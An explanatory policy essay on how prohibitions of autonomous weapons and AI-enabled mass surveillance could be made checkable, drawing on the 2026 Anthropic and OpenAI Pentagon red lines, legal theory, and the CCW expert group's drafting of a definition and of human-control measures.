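# Turning Prohibitions on Autonomous Weapons and Mass Surveillance into Rules That Can Be Checked

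## What a checkable prohibition needs

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Mass surveillance has no agreed legal definition, but the phrase usually means watching large numbers of people without a particular reason to suspect each of them. States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a contract dispute over both subjects.

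In short form, the prohibitions are no fully autonomous weapons and no mass surveillance. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said the company would not supply Claude for "mass domestic surveillance" or for weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets" (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). Two days later, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed nearly the same two uses, mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, among the company's red lines. A red line is a use that a supplier, a law or a treaty forbids whatever the benefit.

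People who accept both sentences can still disagree about what they forbid. For example, a battery that selects and shoots down incoming drones and missiles without a person's order counts as fully autonomous, but some may consider it harmless to people because it targets machines. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column for the legal publication Lawfare, raised this case against Anthropic's wording and added that falling debris from intercepted weapons regularly kills people. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the dispute with Anthropic followed a debate over AI in Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence programme.

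The prohibition on mass surveillance is hard to apply to some ordinary security measures. Cameras at the Pentagon's entrance, for example, could film everyone who approaches and match each face against pictures of known terrorists. Wittes considers this mass surveillance, and legal, while a security officer would call it guarding a building. This is a boundary case, a concrete use that informed people would classify differently under the same wording. A senior official complained of "considerable gray area" around Anthropic's restrictions. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gave Scientific American two possible explanations for the complaint. Nobody may be able to define surveillance in the age of AI, or officials may want the forbidden uses and talk about gray areas to avoid admitting it. While the wording stays vague, an outsider can hardly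 tell which explanation is right.

### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two kinds of legal command by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, whereas "drive safely" is a standard because a court decides after the crash whether 50 was safe on that road in that fog. Rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to use, both for the driver who must guess what a court will think and for the court that must judge past conduct.

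The speed limit is over-inclusive because it forbids a careful driver from doing 55 on an empty motorway slip road, and under-inclusive because it allows a reckless one to do 49 in the fog. "Drive safely" can prohibit the reckless driving and allow the careful driving, but neither driver knows in advance what will count as safe. Attempts to define mass surveillance can be over-inclusive or under-inclusive too. Wittes points out that at some level all processing of very large datasets about people is mass surveillance, so a ban on the whole category would include disease tracking. A ban confined to communications would let the government build a giant DNA database of Americans overseas.

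A prohibition can be short and absolute without being a rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its detail is supplied. "No fully autonomous weapons" is a standard because someone still has to decide later what "fully" means. Standards work tolerably well in traffic law because crashes come to court and judgments accumulate. A classified military programme may never come before a judge, in which case the user's own lawyers decide what the standard means. A supplier screening requests to an AI model has a different problem, because it must answer the same question repeatedly, mostly through software, and cannot hold a hearing each time.

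A prohibition therefore needs enough of its content fixed beforehand for people other than its drafters to apply it. A specification passes the test used here if two independent checkers with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict. Detailed prose alone does not guarantee that. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three AI models the full text of OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, along with a user's request and a model's response, and asked each to judge the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Pairs of judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Together, the two figures imply that guessing would have produced agreement in roughly 48% of cases, since (0.70 − 0.48) / (1 −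 0.48) ≈ 0.42.

All three judges had the same text and the same response, so missing evidence cannot explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues traced much of it to different readings of the principles. The judges were AI models, so the figure does not carry over directly to human inspectors. Nor does it carry over directly to routine cases, because the researchers built the requests to set one value against another. The finding is still relevant because a red line has to hold in boundary cases.

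Agreement between checkers is also not enough. Any two checkers applying a ban on weapons that no human has ever been involved with would always agree, but only because no such weapon exists.

### Seven questions

A prohibition has to answer seven questions to pass the two-checker test and still forbid something. This section uses OpenAI's published contract terms as examples because they go further than a one-sentence prohibition and so make the gaps easier to see.

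1. *What object or act does it cover?* A ban may attach to a weapon, to the AI model inside it, or to one use of that model. For surveillance it may attach to gathering data or to studying data that someone else gathered.
2. *Whom does it bind?* A treaty binds the states that join it, and a contract binds its parties. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement and would need a new one.
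3. *What threshold triggers it?* "Mass" implies a number of people and "fully" implies a degree of human absence. Neither word supplies a figure.
4. *What does it except?* OpenAI's terms bar its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Where none of them requires it, that clause does not apply.
5. *What evidence would show a breach?* OpenAI relies on running its models only in the cloud, where its own classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests, can watch for misuse. A model copied onto a drone would leave the company no such trail.
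6. *Who may see that evidence?* OpenAI has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. The public has no comparable access, and The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect any proof that the lines hold.
7. *What follows a breach?* OpenAI's answer is that it could terminate the contract. Other possible answers include a fine, a prosecution, or nothing at all.

Whoever has the authority to change or interpret a prohibition's wording can change all seven answers. An exception that depends on Pentagon policy would widen or narrow whenever the Pentagon rewrote that policy. OpenAI responds that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. It is harder to fix how the words will be interpreted. A later addition to the contract bars "deliberate" tracking of Americans, and somebody has to decide whether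 a given instance was deliberate. If the customer alone decides, it has much of the power to determine what the contract prohibits.

### The vocabulary of weapons

Definitions of autonomous weapons divide an attack into steps: identifying a target (recognising that something may be one), selecting it (choosing it for attack) and engaging it (using force against it). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses the last two steps, defining an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The weapon's sensors trigger a strike when what they detect matches a generalised target profile, so the user cannot determine beforehand who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

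A second vocabulary describes where the person stands in relation to a decision process, or "loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave three definitions that later writers still cite:

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a person's command.
- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
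- With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks without any human input or interaction.

The terms are convenient but make poor thresholds. *Principles into Practice* discusses the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, detects the target and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if it is drawn around the decision to launch, but out of it if it is drawn around the guidance to the target.

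DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues in *The End of the Loop* for dropping the "loop" vocabulary, finds the same ambiguity in adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to obstructions ahead without the driver's input. A driver who sets the speed and steers is in the loop for driving the car, but only on the loop for keeping a distance from the car ahead. The Air Force's planned "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that takes direction from a human pilot nearby, raises the same question for weapons. If the pilot gives the initial order and the aircraft works out the rest, observers disagree about whether the pilot is in, on or out of the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

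DiNapoli's other objection, which bears more directly on checking, is that being "in the loop" sets no standard for how good the human involvement must be. An officer who studies a target for an hour is in the loop, and so is one who presses "approve" every few seconds. Human Rights Watch partly anticipated this problem by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor's oversight is so limited that the person is effectively absent. Amodei's definition requires humans to be "out of the loop entirely". A ban using Human Rights Watch's wording would therefore cover a drone with one token supervisor, while a ban using Amodei's might not.

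International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever the degree of autonomy. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions IHL and the escalating conflict in the Middle East* (2026) explains that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind every party in every armed conflict, including non-state armed groups. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces the treaty text that contains this test. Precautions means taking all feasible steps to spare civilians. "Excessive" and "feasible" are standards in Kaplow's sense, so a red line that requires only compliance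 with IHL has the same uncertainty and forbids nothing that the law did not already forbid.

### Surveillance as a chain of steps

Surveillance also involves separate steps of collecting, storing, searching and analysing data. For example, a data broker collects location records from phone apps, and an agency buys and stores them. An official searches them for one phone number, or for every phone near a certain building on a given day. Software then analyses the results to infer where each phone's owner sleeps, works and worships, and with whom. A ban can apply to any of these steps, but banning one may leave the others permitted.

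The European Court of Human Rights used a similar division in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). It described the bulk interception of communications in four stages: interception and initial storage, the application of selectors (search terms such as an email address), examination by analysts, and later retention and use of the product. The court noted that the stages do not always occur in strict order, and concluded that the interference with privacy increases as the process advances. *Not So Grand* (2021), a commentary from the Information Law and Policy Centre, highlights this conclusion.

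AI matters most towards the end of the chain, because storage was already cheap but agencies lacked people to look at what they had stored. *The battle over AI warfare and surveillance*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes a hypothetical linguist at the US National Security Agency who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. Managers would save someone so rare for the most important targets, which would limit how many people the agency could listen to. An AI system that handles every dialect at once removes that limit, leaving only computing power and storage as constraints.

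In a February 2026 experiment, reported in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names, removed the direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each person. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly. Each attempt took minutes, where a human investigator might need hours, and cost between $1 and $4, so a million attempts would cost $1 million to $4 million. These users had never hidden their identities, which made them easier to find than most people who write under a pseudonym. On interview transcripts from 33 scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing them, the agent found what the researchers judged to be 9 correct matches. Lermen and colleagues stress that a skilled investigator would also recognise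 the clues the agent used, and that the change is the lower cost of identifying people.

Such prices weaken any safeguard that covers only the acquisition of data. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) reported that US law places few limits on what the government may do with commercially available data, and Amodei worries that AI can assemble these scattered, individually innocuous records into a picture of anyone's life. Wittes would still limit the red line to covert acquisition and leave analysis unrestricted. He argues that a supplier might otherwise stop the military from studying vaccination patterns, or from checking where Americans live in an area it is thinking of bombing. Those are good reasons for exceptions but weaker reasons for leaving out analysis altogether, because analysis is the step that AI has made cheap, and an agency that already holds the records doesn't need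 to acquire them.

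## How the UN talks defined an autonomous weapon

The CCW's member states took up "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) in November 2013 without agreeing what the phrase meant. They held a first informal meeting in Geneva in May 2014 and created a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. They reached a definition on 4 September 2026, when the group adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus. Delegates call the definition, in paragraph 25, a "characterisation" because that word commits states to less than a legal definition would.

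The report's provisions on LAWS apply only to the weapons that paragraph 25 covers. Delegations therefore checked each draft of the paragraph against weapons that armed forces already use, and several objected when they thought a draft would cover ordinary missiles, torpedoes or mines.

### Five earlier definitions

In 2014 the ICRC proposed that states focus on a weapon's "critical functions". It wanted a definition that singled out the functions that raise particular legal concerns, since modern weapons also automate many that don't, such as navigation, flight control and self-diagnosis. According to Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the ICRC first listed four critical functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking a target. In 2015 it folded the preparatory steps into selection, so that to "select" a target meant to search for or detect, identify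 and track it. This left two functions, selecting and attacking, and the Pentagon's definition also uses only selection and engagement.

British officials set a higher threshold for calling a weapon autonomous. In 2018 they gave the expert group the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships since 1980. They said such a system can detect a target from parameters its controller has specified, but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. On that view, a machine that applies a person's criteria does not select the target.

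France and China went further. A 2016 French paper counted a weapon as autonomous only if it had no human supervision at all and no communication link to the chain of command, and it treated such weapons as a future development. China's 2018 position paper listed five features: a lethal payload, no human intervention during the whole task, no way of stopping the machine once started, killing regardless of conditions and targets, and "evolution", meaning that the machine learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

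Three weapons show how much these definitions differ. In its automatic mode, Phalanx searches, tracks and fires with no operator input during the engagement. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies into a preset area, compares radar emissions with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without human approval. The American AGM-88 missile homes in on emissions from a radar its operator has already chosen.

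| Definition | What the weapon must do | Phalanx | Harpy | AGM-88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2015 | Select (including detect and track) and attack | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| United States | Select and engage once activated | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom, 2018 | Detect and select on its own reasoning | No | No | No |
| France, 2016 | Act with no supervision or link at all | No | No | No |
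| China, 2018 | Meet five conditions, including evolution | No | No | No |

Only the British answer on Phalanx is an official verdict. The other entries apply the wording of each definition. Phalanx fails China's conditions because its crew can switch it off, it fires only at objects that fit set criteria, and it does not learn. Harpy also attacks only what matches its library, which does not grow in flight.

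A commander would have little use for a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks regardless of the target, so a state could accept a ban on China's category without giving up anything it owns or wants. The most cited candidate for full independence is the Turkish-made Kargu-2. After its reported use in Libya in March 2020, a UN panel described it as having a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari replies that, even if the panel's account is accurate, it does not establish that the munition developed and validated its own targets. He doubts that any deployed weapon has the computing power and data links to do so.

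### From "or" to "and"

In 2019 the expert group agreed that autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of these weapons. Because the text says "or", autonomy in any one of these functions is enough. With "and", a weapon would fall outside the definition if a person performed any of the three. Sari found that in 2025 supporters of "and" cited the 2019 conclusion as their authority, although the adopted text has "or".

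From 2024 the group worked on successive drafts by its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. The August 2024 version used "and", but added systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks". That clause could have covered decision-support systems, which recommend targets and leave the decision to a person. The November 2024 version dropped the clause and changed the first "and" to "and/or". In May 2025 the chair removed "identify", reasoning that selection already includes it. Some states objected that identifying and selecting are separate phases of targeting, and the ICRC, reversing its 2015 position, proposed putting the word back. The December 2025 draft restored it.

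The December wording below comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Sari's working paper quotes the November and June drafts. His later article, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, quotes the adopted sentence.

| Element | November 2024 | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
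| Parts | "integrated combination" | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated technological components" | components "operating together" |
| Ability | enables the system to | "can" | "can" | "is capable of" |
| Functions | "identify and/or select, and engage" | "identify, select, and engage" | "identify, select, and engage" | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" |
| Death | not in the main sentence | not in the main sentence | not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
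| People | no human intervention | no intervention by "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | none by "a human operating the system" | none by "a human being operating the system" |

The final text requires all three functions, so a checker has to know what each one means. Identification is much harder to define than engagement, for which no participant has proposed a rival meaning. In September 2025 the group discussed a definition under which a system identifies a target when it scans its surroundings and matches a person or object against "a pre-determined target profile". The December draft restored the word but left out that definition. Sari counts five senses of "identify" in the group's records, from detection by a sensor to the legal finding that something is a military objective. Phalanx identifies targets in the sense of matching a profile. If the word meant the legal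 finding, a state could argue that no machine identifies anything and that paragraph 25 therefore applies to nothing.

Sari would focus less on the words that join the three functions and more on how the operator and the system divide the work. People always do some of the identifying, because they build the target profile before launch, so it is more useful to ask what they leave the machine to decide afterwards.

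### What counts as part of the weapon

"Operating together" replaced "functionally integrated" in the text only in the last week of talks. The American delegate complained that the old term "really doesn't work for us", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript. Britain's delegate said that it had no understood definition. The United Arab Emirates thought the old term was technically more precise.

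Sari prefers the old wording on this point. As he reads it, functional integration limited the system to parts that the weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station is not part of the weapon. "Operating together" has no such limit. In a network, one sensor may spot a possible target, another may confirm it, and a launcher elsewhere may fire. These roles may change during the fight, so it may not be possible to list in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

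In den Bosch answered that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids a term that delegations understood differently. His answer is evidence of what he intended, but it is less useful to someone who has to apply the phrase later. The old wording allowed a practical test of whether the weapon would still work without a given part, and the new wording does not clearly require one.

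The words "capable of" widen the gap because, read literally, they could cover any sensor or computer that might supply data for an autonomous attack. Sari points out that such equipment might then need the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires for new weapons. He finds it unclear whether the group intended this, though he does not call it a flaw. Australia told the group that it did not understand the text to cover decision-support systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon, but the main sentence of paragraph 25 does not explicitly exclude them.

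### Capability or purpose

China and India wanted the definition to depend on a weapon's purpose. India proposed replacing "can" with "designed to". China wanted the definition to cover systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", and gave the example of a device that marks or lights up targets on a battlefield. In extreme circumstances, such a device could hit and kill someone, so a definition based on what a weapon can do would count it as a lethal autonomous weapon.

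In den Bosch replied that armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose, according to the United Nations transcript of 31 August. The 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, for example, turned out to be a very effective anti-tank weapon. He added that intentions are not always clear. On 4 September, before the adoption, he read a set of understandings into the record. One was that the definition does not depend on a system's purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered proposals to make it do so but had not adopted them.

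The chair's position works better for checking compliance, because engineers can test what a weapon does, whereas its purpose is recorded mostly in documents that its owner writes and keeps. However, the chair's definition also covers harmless cases such as China's marker. It is also unclear how the definition applies to disabled software, an issue neither side raised in the exchange. If a drone carries code for finding its own targets but the manufacturer has switched that code off, two engineers could disagree about whether the drone is already "capable" of selecting a target.

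### The dispute over "lethal"

The word "lethal" came with the 2013 mandate and caused problems for the next thirteen years, because IHL has no category of lethal weapons and protects civilians against injury and damage to their property as well as death. The May 2025 draft defined "lethal" as "the capacity to cause death to a person", and the chair removed that definition in September. By December the draft had a separate sub-paragraph that kept a weapon within the definition even if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects.

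In the final week, South Korea and the United States supported adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence, and the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said he needed the phrase to get consensus. Panama's delegate asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon severed a civilian's limb but did not kill her. Pakistan said it could consider the phrase only if it described the force a system is able to apply, because if it described the outcome, nobody could tell whether a weapon was covered until after it had fired. The chair made the same point against a Russian proposal to refer to "lethal consequences".

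The sentence adopted four days later nevertheless refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explains that "is capable of" governs everything after it, "including the manner of engagement". A checker therefore asks whether the weapon could kill, and need not wait to see whether it does. Someone who had only the main sentence could reasonably conclude that the weapon must actually kill to meet the definition.

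On this reading, the final words, "without intervention by a human being operating the system", also describe a capability. A supervisor who could stop Phalanx but lets it fire has not intervened, so having a person "on the loop" does not take a weapon outside the definition. Programmers and designers do not operate the system in the ordinary sense, so their work does not count as intervention either. The phrase sets no minimum for how much an operator has to do, so DiNapoli's objection to the "loop" vocabulary applies here too.

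### A class of targets or a specific group

People always tell a weapon something about what to attack, so if any such instruction counted as human selection, no weapon would be autonomous. Sub-paragraph (a) therefore keeps a weapon within the definition even if a person has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or specific group of targets".

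The chair added the exclusion in March 2026, after some delegations warned that the draft would otherwise cover homing missiles and "fire-and-forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the operator after launch. The exclusion resembles the US category of semi-autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), US policy puts some of these missiles in that category because they engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

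Delegates spent much of the final week debating word order. Bangladesh, Panama and the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets" to "specific group of targets". Bangladesh argued that the second wording might let a person name a broad category and leave the machine to pick individual targets within it. Mexico, Pakistan and Austria were ready to drop "group". In den Bosch deliberately kept "specific group of targets". He said that if a person had to determine every member individually, "group" would add nothing to "specific target or targets".

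In his statement on 4 September, he addressed the worry about broad categories by defining a specific group as one that the attackers "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. A system that selects which objects to attack within a category or class is still an autonomous weapon. For example, if an officer watches twelve tanks cross a bridge and launches a missile at that column, the missile falls outside the definition even if it selects which of those tanks to hit. It would meet the definition if the officer set it to attack any tank of that model in the valley.

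An order to attack "the armoured vehicles in that wood" falls between these. The officer has seen six there, but before the missile arrives, two leave and an ambulance with a similar outline drives in. One checker would call the six vehicles a formation that a person identified, while another would call the order a class of targets within a boundary, since the missile must now select which objects belong to it. The chair's example does not settle the matter, and the checkers would need to see the order and the officer's video before they could debate it.

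Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates. Pakistan was concerned about weapons released against a set of targets over an extended period. To address these concerns, the chair proposed on 31 August that attackers must determine the target "and the moment of engagement". Türkiye objected that this wording would cover any system where a person designates the target and the machine picks the moment to fire. Singapore pointed out that nobody can specify the exact moment at which a missile or torpedo will reach a moving target. Britain suggested "circumstances" instead of "moment", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". The understandings that the chair read out on 4 September explain who must determine the group but set no limit on how old that determination may be.

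The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the capability test. An inspector in a warehouse can find out what a missile is able to do, but not whether some future attacker will choose a specific target for it. The same missile can therefore fall inside the definition in one attack and outside it in the next. That is workable for a rule about use, but not well suited to rules about developing, buying or exporting weapons, which have to apply before anyone has planned an attack.

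The chair's explanations do not bind states. The report is not a treaty, and Türkiye stated for the record that it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive. But no delegation challenged the explanations when the chair invited comments, and they settle several cases that the wording leaves open.

### Four weapons under paragraph 25

The definition covers Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun scans for objects that fit set criteria, chooses among them and fires, and it is capable of killing because it can shoot down crewed aircraft. Its defensive purpose does not exempt it. Czechia had asked the group not to cover air and missile defences automatically, but the chair's understanding on capability goes against that request. The same test would apply to Golden Dome interceptors that chose their own targets, though whether they were covered would be arguable if they could hit only uncrewed missiles. Being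 covered does not make a weapon unlawful. France supported a broad definition because the prohibitions and restrictions come in later paragraphs. If a ship's crew designates one approaching aircraft and orders the gun to engage it, the exclusion applies to that engagement. The ship's combat records would show whether the crew or the gun chose the target.

Harpy is the clearest case of a weapon that meets the definition. People choose the search area and the library of radar signatures, and the munition finds the individual radar. Those choices specify a class of targets in the chair's sense, and two checkers with the mission file should agree on that. They should also agree that a munition sent against one located radar, and programmed to attack nothing else, falls outside the definition. If its software would instead switch to another matching radar when the first goes silent, the operator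 has determined only where the search starts.

A drone that loses its radio link can be hard to classify. Suppose a pilot marks a truck on the video feed, jamming cuts the connection, and the drone's software follows the truck until the drone hits it. The pilot determined the specific target, so the drone falls outside the definition even though no person could intervene in the final seconds. Suppose instead that the truck disappears behind a building and the drone picks up a similar one on the far side. If the software is built to look for the best match, the drone has selected a target itself. A checker would need to know when the pilot gave the command and when the link failed, and would need the images the drone used for tracking afterwards. Much of that evidence may be destroyed with the drone unless it sent the data back before the link failed.

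An ordinary anti-vehicle mine probably falls outside the definition because it does not identify or select anything. It explodes when a vehicle sets it off, and Sari argues that such a device makes no choice between alternatives. The group has also treated mines as a matter for Amended Protocol II, a separate part of the CCW. Yet the main sentence of paragraph 25 does not mention mines, so their exclusion depends on the meaning of "identify" and "select", which the group left undefined. A mine that detects engine sounds, compares them with stored signatures and launches a warhead only at tanks works much like Harpy, except that it waits on the ground for a target to pass. If "identify" means matching a target to a profile, that mine is an autonomous weapon.

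## How the UN talks defined human control, and why no treaty followed

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons that the expert group's September 2026 report covers. The paragraphs on what people must do when they use such a weapon were just as contentious, and Canada's delegate described them as central to the final week's discussions. The wording changed several times over thirteen years, usually to satisfy states that wanted no new legal duty.

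### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons, began to call for "meaningful human control". It argued that international law required such control over every individual attack. *Filling the Empty Box*, a 2019 commentary by Amoroso and Tamburrini, credits the phrase's quick success partly to its "constructive ambiguity". Governments could agree that people should stay in control even if they disagreed about where automation ends and autonomy begins. But even supporters had not settled what made control "meaningful", and the commentary calls the requirement "little more than an empty box".

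They proposed to fill it with five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses one.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks after activation with no further human involvement.

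Level 1 or 2 would be the default, and states could agree on exceptions. Level 3 would be enough for targets that commanders had chosen at the planning stage. Level 4 might be enough for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets and shells. Loitering would always count in favour of level 1 or 2, so Harpy would break the default rule. The scheme is fairly easy to check because an inspector could often tell from a weapon's controls which level it was running at. It does less to ensure that the person's involvement is meaningful, because a hurried approval still counts as level 3.

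The UN group did not adopt anything like this. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions", but the United States and other major military powers opposed one. The eleven guiding principles that the group adopted in 2019 do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". Under them, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and "human-machine interaction" should ensure compliance with international law, in a form that depends on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. The principles left out the claim about individual attacks and went no further than compliance with existing law, although supporters of meaningful human control kept pressing for it.

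The word "control" returned in the group's later drafts as part of the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Meaningful" had implied a minimum, although nobody had specified it. With "context-appropriate", the minimum could vary with each weapon and each attack. In March 2026, several states still wanted to make the phrase binding throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

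### "Control and human judgment"

In the final week, the chair reversed the wording to "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer described "control". Israel had objected to the old phrase because it could suggest that people must keep controlling a system while it runs. Its delegate said people could also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. Britain supported the change and argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs.

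Norway was very sceptical of the reversal and said the old phrase was "already a major concession". According to the UN transcript of the debate, Pakistan's delegate warned that readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. In a statement to the same session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states to attach "human" to both words.

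The chair's draft partly met this objection with a sentence allowing human beings to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with IHL. Pakistan thought the proviso created a new gap. A commander could satisfy the paragraph by making that determination in good faith before launch, even if they had no way to restrain the weapon afterwards. Suppose a munition has six hours to search a valley for tanks, and a column of refugees enters after two. The commander's determination at launch may have been reasonable, but the commander could not stop the weapon if it then endangered the refugees.

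Ireland proposed that people must also keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene. Norway, which supported Ireland, answered that the wording did not demand constant control, because people would need the capacity only when the law required them to judge the situation again. Israel objected to requiring a human determination for each use.

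A week after the adoption, delegates described the result at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair said the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Italy's delegate confirmed that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. The December 2025 draft had referred in the same place to "international law, in particular IHL". Norway had considered the two references roughly equivalent, but Pakistan had argued that rules for armed conflict cover only some of the relevant duties, because others arise before anyone considers an attack.

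### What an inspector could measure

The December draft came closest to a specification in its list of operational measures. The table shows the provisions of that draft, which the GGE on LAWS used as its working text, and what had happened to each by September.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" | Still a prohibition in the final week |
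| Making, stockpiling or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Chair removed it on 3 September |
| Lawful use | "may only be used" in accordance with IHL | "must only be used" in accordance with the law applicable in armed conflict |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" | "Control and human judgment", direct or indirect |
| Force of the measures | States "should ensure" control through them | States disagreed whether the list was binding |
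| Target types, duration and area | Limits, with no figures | In the final week's draft, with no figures |
| Number of engagements | A limit, with no figure | Chair left it out in the final week |
| Perimeter and military targets | A "defined perimeter" and only "military objects" | Chair had removed this item by July |
| Mission parameters | No significant change by the system "without human intervention" | In the draft on 4 September, but missing from the adopted report |
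| Deactivation | Possible "in a timely manner", or the weapon disables itself | In the final week's draft |
| Legal reviews | States "should" review new and significantly modified weapons | "must" on the last afternoon, but no agreement on modified weapons |

The paragraph on manufacture and transfer was the largest cut. In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that some of them could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. "Should" would have been worse because it risked weakening duties that states already have, so he removed the paragraph and left the subject to future negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia wanted the report to deal with the risk that buyers pass such weapons on.

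The limit on a system changing its own mission parameters seems to have disappeared within hours of the adoption. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye's delegate was still explaining how her country understood paragraph 36(d), which contained the limit. A week later, France listed it among the elements missing from the report. Israel had earlier proposed to rule out only changes that would violate IHL, because a lawful software update might happen within preset limits without a person's involvement. Removing the limit also weakens the others, since a weapon could then enlarge its own search area.

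The number of engagements is easier to verify than anything else on the list, because an inspector only has to count. Those who supported cutting it from the draft considered it part of the "scale of operation", a phrase the draft kept. Norway accepted that the broader phrase covered it but wanted the specific limit back, so that a person would have to authorise any attacks beyond a certain number. Nigeria and the ICRC also asked the chair to restore it.

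States also disagreed about whether they had to apply the measures. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel wanted the list to begin with "can include, where appropriate". The ICRC's delegate replied that the measures were already a minimum and would become meaningless as options. Norway praised the chair's opening words for making the list neither mandatory nor optional. This wording was useful for reaching consensus, but even if two checkers agreed that a state had ignored a measure, they could not say whether it had done anything wrong. Italy said the report contained measures that put human judgment and control into concrete form, while Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on applying them in practice.

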